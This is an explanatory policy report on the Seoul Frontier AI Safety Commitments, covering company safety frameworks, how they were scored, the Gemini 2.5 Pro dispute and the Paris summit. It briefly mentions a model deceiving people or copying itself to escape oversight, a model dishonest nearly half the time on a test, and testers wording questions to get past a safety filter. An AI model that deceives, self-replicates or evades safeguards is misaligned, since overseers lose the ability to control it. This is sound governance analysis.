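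Capability thresholds also fit awkwardly with paragraph IV, which lets a company go ahead only if the risk remaining after safeguards is below the threshold. A filter that blocks questions about nerve agents makes a model safer but no less capable, so a model that has crossed a capability threshold is still above it with the filter on. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on safety frameworks avoids this problem by making the test whether the company has developed "effective safeguards" for that capability. This reading is sensible, but "effective" is less precise than a numerical threshold.

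### One model, from assessment to decision

Suppose a company called Tarn is training a new model. Its framework has a threshold for biological weapons, based on a trial in which 50 volunteers with no laboratory training try to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Using only web search, two of them (4%) write a plan that experts think would work. Tarn has announced that it would consider the risk intolerable if more than 15% succeeded with its model's help.

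Tarn runs the trial halfway through training, as part of the risk assessment in paragraph I, and 8% succeed. Under paragraph II it has to monitor how close the model is to the threshold, so it plans another trial. By the end of training, 40% succeed with a version that has no safeguards.

Tarn then applies the safeguards it described under paragraph III. It trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and adds a filter, and the success rate falls to 6%. Under paragraph IV, it could now release the model. But outside testers find a way to word questions that gets past the filter, and 30% of volunteers succeed using it. After two months of repairs, the figure is 18%, which is still too high. Tarn can keep working on the safeguards or consider giving the model only to vetted laboratories, because the context in which a model is used counts towards its risk. Tarn has promised not to release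 the model at all if neither option brings the risk below the threshold.

The promise not to *develop* a model matters mainly because of theft. A thief who copied Tarn's weights might recover the version with which 40% succeeded, so good filters are not enough if security is poor. G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, later made this distinction in its own framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes. G42 must restrict a model's deployment if it can't achieve the necessary protection against misuse, and must pause work on making the model more capable if it can't achieve the necessary security.

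The other paragraphs support this decision. Tarn needs to make someone responsible for applying the framework (paragraph VI), and it should keep improving its trials (paragraph V), because 18% of 50 volunteers is nine people and 14% is seven, so two volunteers could decide whether the model is released. Tarn should then publish an account of what it did, probably without the wording that beat the filter, and explain the outside testers' role (paragraphs VII and VIII).

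### Where the company decides

Tarn made nearly all of these decisions itself, including the 15% threshold. If it had chosen 20%, the repaired model would have passed. Home governments and other "trusted actors" are supposed to advise on thresholds, but each company decides who counts as trusted and doesn't have to take their advice.

The text doesn't list which risks are severe, either. The Frontier Model Forum wanted frameworks to cover cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and saw no broad consensus on other risks. By contrast, METR reports that the risks in the framework of Cohere, a Canadian developer, include malware, child sexual exploitation and illegal discrimination. In the UK government's announcement, Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, had already welcomed the shift in attention to misinformation, data security and bias.

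A company also judges for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold, though it should consider outside evaluations "as appropriate". *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) argues for hiring outside reviewers because it is often unclear whether companies follow their own frameworks. By then, Anthropic and G42 had committed to commission such reviews. The commitments also don't define "deploy", so a company could argue that a dangerous model used only by its own staff has not been deployed.

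Under paragraph VII, companies may withhold information if publishing it would increase risk, or if it is commercially sensitive and the harm from disclosing it would be disproportionate to the benefit to society. Each company makes this judgment itself, although it has a financial interest in the outcome. It should still share the withheld details with trusted actors, such as its home government, again "as appropriate". Paragraph VIII is easier to satisfy because a company that involves no outsiders can comply by saying so.

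### The White House list again

The companies also promised, in a less noticed passage before the eight paragraphs, to implement "current best practices". These cover the same eight subjects as the White House commitments, in the same order, from red-teaming to helping with the world's greatest challenges.

Seven of the original 16 companies had never accepted the White House list, so the Seoul text extended much of it to firms in China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, as well as to Elon Musk's xAI. The Seoul text has no clause ending the promises once regulation is in place.

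Most of the detail in the White House list is gone, however. The Seoul companies only have to "work toward information sharing" and don't have to set up or join a forum. Their public reports need to cover only a model's capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses, not the safety evaluations and adversarial testing that the White House list included. The transparency promise in paragraph VII applies only to paragraphs I to VI, so companies never promised to report whether they were following these best practices.

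In a separate document the following day, the *Seoul AI Business Pledge* ("The World and Japan" Database, 2024), technology companies made broader statements about developing the AI industry and improving people's lives.

### Who signed

| Headquarters | Original signatories, May 2024 | Added, February 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia |
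| China | Zhipu.ai | MiniMax, 01.AI |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | |
| Canada | Cohere | |
| France | Mistral AI | |

The UK government described the original 16 as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world", which was roughly true of American companies but not of Chinese ones. The other four joined three days before the Paris summit opened, and MLex noted that they significantly increased Chinese representation. They did not include DeepSeek, whose cheap and sophisticated model had just sent Nvidia's share price plummeting, or Alibaba, although it had backed both Zhipu and MiniMax. The Chinese government did not sign the Seoul summit's declaration by countries, according to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation.

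The promises may also restrain fewer companies than signed them, because a signatory that is always a year behind the leaders may never have a model that its framework has to cover.

### How much is the promise not to build worth?

Unlike the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments connected test results to the decision to release a model. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) calls the promise not to develop or deploy dangerous models "a strong pre-commitment" that puts preventing emergencies ahead of commercial pressure. In the UK government's press release, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, singled out the same promise and added that regulation would have to accompany it. None of the company representatives quoted in the press release mentioned the promise.

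*From Turing to Tomorrow* points out that the commitments drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. The new part was that rival companies in several countries accepted the same conditional promise, in a text that two governments published. The promise is much weaker than a ban. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) compares work on intolerable AI risks, which it traces back to Seoul, with the treaties against chemical weapons and landmines. Those treaties prohibit the weapons, whereas a Seoul signatory can build any model if it believes its safeguards are good enough.

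Critics object that a company can make the promise meaningless by choosing a threshold it will never reach. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) puts "voluntary" in quotation marks when describing the industry's "self-imposed" limits. Some of the frameworks that followed support the objection. xAI's framework, as METR quotes it, allows the company to release a model that is dishonest slightly less than half the time on a test called MASK. Meta would stop developing a model only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack and the company couldn't reduce that risk, so a dangerous model could apparently pass if a rival's model already offered the same help. OpenAI instead compares the help a model gives with biological weapons to the tools available in 2021, so a rival's recent release would not excuse a dangerous model.

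Despite this objection, the promise has some value. Paragraph II requires companies to explain their thresholds and give examples of intolerable situations, so outsiders can spot and criticise a bad threshold, as they now can with xAI's. Ben Garfinkel of GovAI expected the commitments to help the public judge whether individual companies were doing enough. But the public has no agreed standard for making that judgement. Governments promised at the same summit to work on shared thresholds, but *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found that nobody had published a universally accepted set.

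A more serious weakness is that a company that stops development loses ground to rivals that carry on. On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped its own commitment to pause. An executive told TIME that it made little sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) argues that if careful developers pause alone, those with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may end up less safe. The policy now separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do.

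In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for GovAI, Williams and Freund mostly accepted this reasoning. They had always thought it unlikely that Anthropic would really pause, and preferred an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also wrote that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could force expensive safeguards or a pause. Any company that both sets a threshold and judges whether it has crossed it has the same incentive. Williams and Freund worried most that Anthropic had become more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

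The Seoul clause makes no exception for what rivals do, but Anthropic's old promise did. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the company's new policy, wrote in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers weren't adhering to similar ones.

Whether Anthropic broke its Seoul promise depends on an ambiguous sentence in the commitments, which lets companies' "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)" to the three outcomes evolve if they explain the changes publicly. If the paragraphs themselves are the approaches, a company can drop even the promise not to build a dangerous model if it gives its reasons, which Anthropic did. If companies may change only how they carry out the paragraphs, Anthropic's new policy is hard to reconcile with paragraph IV. In July 2026, Anthropic still listed the Seoul commitments among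 those it was "meeting and working towards".

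## Did companies publish the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul?

Most companies published something, though often less than they had promised. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a safety framework by March 2025, most of them by the 10 February deadline. Six have published nothing. At the end of 2025, only six of the twelve frameworks included both thresholds and conditions for halting the release and development of a dangerous model.

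### Who published, and when

The count of 12 comes from METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a running list of the documents.

| Company | Document | First version | Out by 10 February 2025? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy | September 2023 | Yes |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework | December 2023 | Yes |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework | May 2024 | Yes |
| Magic | AGI Readiness Policy | July 2024 | Yes |
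| Naver | AI Safety Framework | 2024 | Yes |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| G42 | Frontier AI Safety Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| Cohere | Secure AI Frontier Model Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| Amazon | Frontier Model Safety Framework | February 2025 | Yes |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework | Draft dated 20 February 2025 | Draft at most |
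| Nvidia | Frontier AI Risk Assessment | By March 2025 | Unclear |
| IBM | Summary of existing governance practices | Not in METR's count | No framework for severe risks |
| Samsung Electronics | On-device AI Safety Framework | Not in METR's count | Narrower document |
| 01.AI | None | | No |
| Inflection AI | None | | No |
| MiniMax | None | | No |
| Mistral AI | None | | No |
| Technology Innovation Institute | None | | No |
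| Zhipu (now Z.ai) | None | | No |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had frameworks before the Seoul summit, so the promise can't have caused those three. But Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft and Amazon all published theirs in the first ten days of February 2025, just before the deadline. Some of them may also have been preparing for European rules, but the timing makes it very likely that the Seoul deadline played a part. This is better evidence that a promise changed companies' behavior than any available for the White House commitments.

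The *International AI Safety Report* found that the number of companies with frameworks more than doubled in 2025, which is also consistent with these dates. Five of the signatories had a framework at the end of 2024.

Some counts reach 14 by including IBM and Samsung. METR treats them separately because IBM summarised how it already governed AI, without a framework for severe risks, and Samsung's document covers AI that runs on a device such as a phone. Both companies had agreed to a text about severe risks. Such companies may have little need for a plan about nerve agents, but a short document explaining why their models posed no severe risks would have come closer to what they agreed to.

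xAI is the awkward case. Its draft is dated ten days after the deadline, although Wiggers (2025), in *xAI’s promised safety report is MIA*, reported that the company published a draft at that month's summit, so an earlier copy probably existed. xAI had given itself until 10 May to finish the framework and missed that date too. The final version is dated 20 August 2025.

xAI released Grok 4 in July, between the draft and the final version. The draft had included specific thresholds for dangerous abilities, and Grok 4 exceeded the ones for hacking, according to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025). The final version, published a month after the release, no longer contained those thresholds. xAI broke no rule in force, since the document was only a draft. Still, this is a clear example of why a company shouldn't be free to choose its limits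 after it has seen the test results.

### Did the documents contain what companies had promised?

The eight paragraphs of the Seoul text work fairly well as a checklist. The table applies them to Anthropic's policy as it stood from May 2025 to February 2026 and to Cohere's framework. It draws on METR's December 2025 comparison of the twelve documents and on scores from Stelling and colleagues.

| Paragraph | Anthropic, version 2.2 | Cohere |
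|---|---|---|
| I. Assess risks, including before release | Yes, with set times for testing | No set times for testing |
| II. Set thresholds | Yes | No capability thresholds |
| III. Explain how safeguards keep risk within them | Yes, safeguards tied to each threshold | Safeguards, but no threshold to tie them to |
| IV. Say what happens if safeguards fall short | Conditions for halting release and development | Neither |
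| V. Keep improving | Plans to update the policy | Plans to update the framework |
| VI. Put someone in charge | An executive role, described in detail | A similar role, barely described |
| VII. Tell the public | Policy published | Framework published |
| VIII. Explain how outsiders are involved | Outside reviews of compliance | Some outside oversight |

One of Anthropic's thresholds was a model's ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold covered helping moderately resourced states with their weapons programmes. Once a model crossed a threshold, Anthropic had to have a stated level of security and safeguards in place or hold the model back. Readers could therefore tell from a test result roughly what the company was supposed to do next.

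Cohere's framework lists malware among its risks, but METR found no level of ability at which the company would have to strengthen its safeguards, and no condition under which it would stop developing or deploying a model. Cohere could therefore release a model ten times better at writing malware than its current one without violating the framework.

Cohere says it left out radiological and nuclear risks, and the risk of models copying themselves, all of which some other companies cover, because it thought studies of their likelihood were "limited in their methodological maturity and transparency". That view is defensible, and the Seoul text lets each company choose its risks, but paragraph II makes no exception for companies that doubt a risk. A company that thinks a danger is remote can set a threshold, explain that its models are far from reaching it, and continue its work with little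 extra effort.

The other ten frameworks lie between these two. METR recorded whether each framework contained certain elements but did not assess their quality. It found that nine of the twelve had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting release and eight had conditions for halting development. Only seven companies said they intended to test a model's full capabilities, which matters because a weaker test can miss a dangerous ability. Only Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft had all four elements.

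The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, had reached a similar number using a different method. In its Seoul tracker, the group judged the original 16 signatories on five components of the promise and gave each company a letter grade. Nine days after the deadline, it announced that ten of the 16 had not publicly fulfilled every component. Six companies got an F, and the best grade was Anthropic's B−. The group found risk thresholds vague and incomplete at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft, but credited several frameworks with covering serious dangers such as biological weapons and deceptive models.

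Six companies therefore passed on every component, but they can't be the same six that had all of METR's elements, because METR's six included Meta, which The Midas Project named among the failures. Meta revised its framework in July 2025, before METR's comparison, which may explain part of the difference. A letter grade also depends heavily on how generously the grader reads phrases like "as appropriate". Both groups found that roughly a third of the signatories did everything the promise asked on paper.

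### How good were the frameworks?

A company can meet every requirement on the Seoul checklist with a weak document. Stelling and colleagues, then all at the non-profit SaferAI, therefore assessed the twelve frameworks against 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in older industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They grouped the criteria under four equally weighted headings: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process.

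Each company was scored from 0% to 100% on each criterion. A bare mention earned 10%, a partial treatment 25% and a moderately detailed one 50%. Firm promises scored higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored the first three groups of criteria and another scored governance. Two more then checked all 780 scores for consistency.

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Analysing risks | Identifying risks |
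|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| Nvidia | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
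| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 17% | 16% |
| Best of every company combined | 54% | 75% | 54% | 39% | 47% |

Many of the criteria go well beyond what anyone promised in Seoul, so Anthropic's 34% does not mean that it kept a third of its promise. For example, Stelling and colleagues looked for internal auditors, on which seven companies scored zero, and for a dedicated executive risk officer, on which the median score was zero. They also looked for a process for discovering kinds of risk that nobody had thought of, and almost every company scored zero. A company could follow all eight Seoul paragraphs and still score badly. Stelling and colleagues call their benchmark "aspirational" and think low scores may be natural in such a young field.

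The 54% in the last row is more useful because it measures companies against each other. It is the score a company would get by copying the best of the twelve on each of the 65 criteria, and it is three times the median. For example, if there were only two equally weighted criteria, a company that scored 75% on audits and 10% on thresholds would average 42.5%, and one that scored 10% and 50% would average 30%. A company that copied the better practice on each would get 62.5%.

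A company therefore can't easily argue that any one of these better commitments is impossible when a competitor has already made it, though adopting all of them together might be harder than the combined score implies. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could most easily copy practices from banks or airlines. In risk analysis, even the best commitments combined score only 39%, so at least part of the problem is that nobody has worked out how to do it well. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, although paragraph II asks for something very close to that.

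The study has some weaknesses. SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which then came third. Stelling and colleagues disclose this and publish the reasoning behind every score, so readers can check for favouritism. Another weakness is that they scored only what companies wrote in their frameworks, which put Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that also covers what companies do, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

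A company may also fail to do what its framework says. xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, but Stelling and colleagues point out that it released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which a developer normally describes a model and its safety tests. The scores can't show whether a company has set a threshold so high that no model would reach it, either.

### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

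The best-known accusation that a company broke its Seoul promise is against Google, which had published its framework on time. On 25 March 2025, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, arguably the most capable model released by then, without publishing any results from its safety tests.

| Date in 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 25 March | Google makes the model available as "experimental" |
| 3 April | A Google executive explains the missing model card by the model's experimental status |
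| 9 April | Google does not answer Fortune's questions about testing by the British institute |
| 16 April | Google publishes a short model card, with no mention of outside testers |
| 28 April | Google adds detailed results and mentions "third-party external testers", unnamed |
| 29 August | Sixty British parliamentarians publish a letter of complaint |

The table's timeline comes from TIME's account and *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*, a briefing by PauseAI, the campaign group that organised the letter. In the fuller model card of 28 April, Google reported "significant" but not yet dangerous improvements in areas including hacking.

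In the letter, the parliamentarians accused Google of a "failure to honour" its commitments. According to Nolan (2025), in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*, the signatories, who included former defence secretary Des Browne, asked Google to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it, publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and disclose who the outside testers were and when they did their work.

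Google replied that it was "fulfilling our public commitments", including those made in Seoul. It said its models underwent rigorous checks by outside testers, including the British AI Security Institute and the private testers Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis. But Google told TIME that it had shared Gemini 2.5 Pro with the institute only after releasing the model. A year earlier, Google DeepMind had been the only leading developer to give the institute early access.

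Whether this broke the Seoul promise depends on which of its paragraphs is applied. Paragraph I required Google to assess the model's risks before deploying it. Google said it had done so internally, and nobody has shown otherwise. The paragraph asks companies to consider outside evaluations only "as appropriate", so giving the institute the model late was not a clear breach. PauseAI alleged only that Google had violated the "spirit" of this paragraph.

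PauseAI has a better case under paragraph VIII, which asks companies to explain how outsiders, such as governments, are involved in assessing risks. For a month, Google explained nothing about outside testing of this model, and then it disclosed only that there were some outside testers, whom it didn't name. Google could correctly reply that paragraph VIII sets no date and doesn't clearly require an explanation for every model, but it still explained little, and it declined to answer a direct question about government testing.

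The excuse that the model was experimental is the weakest part of Google's defence, because days after the launch Google had offered the model to all of its hundreds of millions of free users. Google could make the argument because the Seoul text doesn't define "deploy". But if calling a model experimental were enough, any company could postpone its promises for as long as it liked.

Fortune (2025) also argued that Google had broken its White House promise to publish reports on major new models, and that Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly powerful enough to count. The promise specified what a report should cover but set no deadline for publishing it.

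Other companies had arguably done as badly as Google. OpenAI took 22 days to publish a safety report on its Deep Research tool, the same delay as Google's first model card, and published none for GPT-4.1 on the grounds that it was "not a frontier model". At the time of the letter, xAI had still not released a safety report for Grok 4. PauseAI's British director told TIME that the group had singled out Google because DeepMind is based in London.

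### The position in 2026

By mid-2026, the leading American companies had updated or replaced their frameworks, partly because laws in California and the EU had begun to require such documents. The table is based on the comparison in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence up to 3 June. The institute campaigns for stronger action on extreme risks from AI.

| Company | Version compared | Thresholds | Holding back a dangerous model |
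|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.2, April 2026 | Kept, mostly in words | No longer promises to pause alone |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2, April 2025 | Kept, mostly in words | Kept, but may relax safeguards if a rival lacks them |
| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, April 2026 | Kept, in words | Review before release; promise to pause weakened |
| Meta | Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, April 2026 | Kept, some with numbers | Promise to pause weakened |
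| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | Numbers for some risks | No procedure links a breach to the release decision |

All five companies therefore still have thresholds, but they define severe harm differently. OpenAI's definition starts at thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. xAI's starts at more than a hundred deaths or $1 billion in damage. Exceeding xAI's numerical limits also doesn't trigger any particular safeguard.

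Companies have a worse record on the clause about not deploying. The institute's seven reviewers found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause unilaterally. According to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), the panel thought this had undermined frameworks across the industry. Several reviewers are known for their concern about advanced AI, and a different panel might have graded less harshly, but the changes are in the companies' own documents.

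OpenAI still commits not to deploy a model with "High" capabilities until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But if another company releases a comparable model without equivalent safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, provided that it publicly acknowledges the change, the overall risk of severe harm does not increase, and its safeguards remain more protective than the other company's.

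This makes some sense, because if anyone can already get dangerous help from a rival's model, withholding the same help protects few people. But repeated adjustments could greatly weaken safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards are at 8 on a scale from 0 to 10 when a rival releases a model at 4. OpenAI could drop to 5 and still be more protective. If the rival then drops to 2, OpenAI could go to 3. Each step might look harmless compared with the last, while the public's protection falls by more than half. Stelling and colleagues warned about this kind of collective weakening, since several companies measure their risks against their competitors'.

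Anthropic also allows itself to compare its models and safeguards with competitors' when deciding whether to go ahead. If that comparison plays a major role, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that elects board members, must explicitly approve the decision. This is a real check, though an internal one. METR's *Published company policies* shows nine versions of the policy since September 2023, five of them in 2026. In May, version 3.3 replaced the one in the table, and the latest is 3.4.

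Anthropic and Meta told the institute that they had fully implemented most of their frameworks, while OpenAI and Google DeepMind said implementation was still in progress. Ranking the companies by these self-reports would be rash, since an ambitious framework takes longer to implement than a modest one.

The six companies that had published nothing are still not on METR's list of frameworks. The Future of Life Institute confirmed in July 2026 that Mistral and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) had no public framework more than a year after the deadline. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which had not signed the Seoul commitments, had none either.

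Mistral complained to Axios that the institute's index penalises companies that release their weights openly. The company argued that businesses using its models can add whatever safety controls they need, and that models outsiders can examine are a check on the power of a few companies. That may be a good argument for open models, but it doesn't explain why Mistral hasn't published a framework. Mistral was already releasing open models when it made the promise, and Meta published a framework while doing the same. Mistral has since signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which companies give the EU's AI Office a safety framework, so it may well have an unpublished one.

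## What did the Paris summit do about frontier safety?

The AI Action Summit, held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, was the deadline for the companies' safety frameworks. In their final statement, the governments did little more than acknowledge that companies had made promises. In Seoul, 27 countries and the EU had also said they would work on shared thresholds for severe AI risks, and hoped to have proposals ready before Paris. They missed that target, and the Paris statement didn't mention thresholds.

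### The programme and the final statement

France hosted the summit and India co-chaired it. According to the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the preparations followed five tracks: public interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance. Safety was part of the trust in AI track, where the organisers planned to "take stock of existing voluntary safety and security commitments" by the leading companies.

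The final statement contains no results from any stocktaking. The copy published by the Prime Minister of Canada lists six priorities, including wider access to AI, sustainability and the future of work. Only one mentions safety, in a list of seven qualities that AI should have. The signatories refer to the companies' promises in half a sentence, where they commend the Bletchley Park and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". In diplomatic texts, noting something usually means acknowledging that it exists without endorsing it. The statement doesn't mention the safety frameworks or which companies had published one.

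Nobody could have properly reviewed all the companies' frameworks by the 11th, because several had been published only days earlier. But the governments could have used the statement to ask the OECD or the safety institutes to report back in six months, and they did not.

The hosts explained their wider agenda mainly in terms of who benefits from AI. Anne Bouverot, President Macron's special envoy for the summit, wrote in the press kit that people the organisers consulted did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI, and that she wanted a shift "from science fiction to reality". Only seven countries took part in all the main international AI initiatives, and 119 took part in none. The organisers feared that a few private companies would control the technology, and that projects with a clear public benefit, such as fighting cancer, would suffer from scattered effort and scarce data. They also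 cited forecasts that AI would need ten times as much energy in 2026 as in 2023.

These concerns led to some projects. techUK's *What were the outcomes of the Paris AI Action Summit?* lists Current AI, a $400 million investment in public interest AI, and a coalition of 91 partners on AI's environmental impact. In the statement, governments also welcomed an observatory on AI's energy use and backed a network of observatories on its effects on jobs.

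France had commercial reasons for the agenda too. The press kit has four pages on the country's AI industry, including its cheap nuclear electricity for data centres, and CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that France announced more than €109 billion in investment commitments.

The organisers also wrote in the AI Action Summit press kit that AI companies faced very strict commitments but loose accountability, because no competent institutions existed to check on them. That describes the Seoul commitments well as they stood in February 2025, although "very strict" is generous. The summit statement did not create such an institution or give the job to an existing one.

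### Why the US and the UK did not sign

The Canadian copy lists 58 countries, including China and India, along with the EU and the African Union Commission. It does not list the UK or the US.

A UK government spokesperson said the declaration lacked "enough practical clarity on global governance" and did not do enough to address "harder questions around national security", according to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. Five months later, a British minister gave the same explanation almost word for word in a letter to a member of the House of Lords (Twycross, 2025). She added that the government agreed with much of the text and had signed separate agreements at the summit on sustainability and cybersecurity.

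Not everyone was convinced. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI and data on society, told the BBC it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with. Downing Street denied some people's suspicion that Britain was following Washington, saying "This isn't about the US, this is about our own national interest". The official explanation does fit the text, which has no passage on national security. It is harder to explain why a government with those concerns didn't publicly press for the thresholds that Britain, under a different prime minister, had promised nine months earlier to work on.

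The US declined to give its reasons, according to the Law Gazette, so the best evidence of them is Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety, according to The Spectator's transcript. He added that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future, and warned that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".

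A stronger safety section would probably have made the US less likely to sign, while its absence may have helped deter Britain from signing. Herbie Bradley, formerly of the British institute, had predicted the American refusal after reading a leaked draft, which Transformer published in *Leaked* the week before the summit. Transformer wrote that the draft's emphasis on "diversity", "inclusivity" and "sustainability" would be a problem for the Trump administration.

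### The governments' own promise

The day after the companies made their commitments, ministers at the AI Seoul Summit issued the *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). Its signatories planned to work with companies, academics and civil society to identify the thresholds at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without appropriate safeguards. They had "the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the summit in France. China took part in the discussions but did not sign.

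In the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, the technology secretary, Michelle Donelan, contrasted the companies' promise to set thresholds "beyond which they won't release their models" with the countries' commitment to set thresholds "where risks become severe".

The invented company Tarn illustrates the difference. Without safeguards, its model helped 40% of untrained volunteers plan the production of a dangerous virus. If governments had agreed that a model poses a severe risk once that figure reaches 10%, Tarn's model would need safeguards regardless of Tarn's own framework. Tarn would still decide how much risk to tolerate with the safeguards on, a limit it had set at 15%. But a rival with no threshold for biological weapons could no longer treat the subject as optional, because outsiders could compare its model with the governments' figure.

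The ministers had named two dangers to start from. One was a model that gives non-state actors, such as terrorists, meaningful help in getting chemical or biological weapons. The other was a model that escapes human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. The ministers also listed factors to consider, including a model's safeguards, how people might misuse it and how many people it reaches, but gave no figures for any of them.

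The work that followed was mostly research. The dates below come from the OECD (2025), the OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI*, the *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) and *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU announce their plan in Seoul |
| August to October 2024 | The OECD consults the public and surveys 166 experts |
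| November 2024 | Researchers present preliminary results to an OECD expert group |
| January 2025 | The Future Society, a non-profit, and its partners call for concrete thresholds at the Paris summit |
| 7 February 2025 | Experts discuss thresholds at a panel in the summit week |
| 10 and 11 February 2025 | Governments leave thresholds out of the Paris statement |
| August 2025 | The full survey appears |

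The consultation was still at an early stage. The OECD asked whether computing power was a suitable basis for thresholds, what other kinds of threshold might work, how to measure real systems against them, and what to require of a system that exceeded one. The full survey, published six months after the summit, still described both the choice of thresholds and the way to set them as unclear.

The think tank CFG had suggested that the Seoul signatories use the Paris summit to agree on steps for the following months towards compatible ways of managing AI risks, starting with thresholds. It pointed out that other safety-critical industries already use international risk thresholds. Bouverot had said she wanted concrete actions instead of more voluntary commitments, and CFG argued that such an agreement would count as one. The request was modest, since governments would only have had to agree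 on a plan of work.

Responsibility for the missed deadline is spread widely. The ministerial statement made all 28 signatories jointly responsible and named no lead country or body to draft the proposals. Britain and South Korea had chaired the Seoul summit, and Donelan had said Britain would "continue to play the leading role". France had signed the Seoul statement and then controlled the agenda in Paris. The OECD and the British institute convened the experts at the summit, but neither could agree to a threshold on behalf of 27 countries.

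### Did Paris abandon the work?

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, called the draft Paris statement "a wasted opportunity to build upon the historic progress" of Bletchley Park and Seoul, and "wholly devoid of any action to address AI risk". Transformer noted that the draft contained neither thresholds nor a roadmap for developing them. The criticism also applies to the final version, because the passage on the earlier summits did not change.

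Anthropic, one of the companies that had made the Seoul commitments, was also disappointed. It called the summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to give more attention to security risks. It welcomed the companies' safety plans but thought governments should do more than they had offered, by enforcing transparency about the plans and helping measure dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, including through outside evaluators. A company that already publishes its plans has some self-interest in such a request, since a transparency rule would require more new work from rivals that don't.

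A more charitable interpretation is that the companies' obligations never depended on the Paris summit. Wilhelm (2025), in *AI Policy Corner*, wrote that the voluntary commitments "remain for the 20 signatories", but considered their future an open question as the summits' focus shifted. The Seoul text set a deadline for publishing frameworks but didn't require the next host to assess them. Meanwhile, technical work continued in settings better suited to it than a meeting of heads of state.

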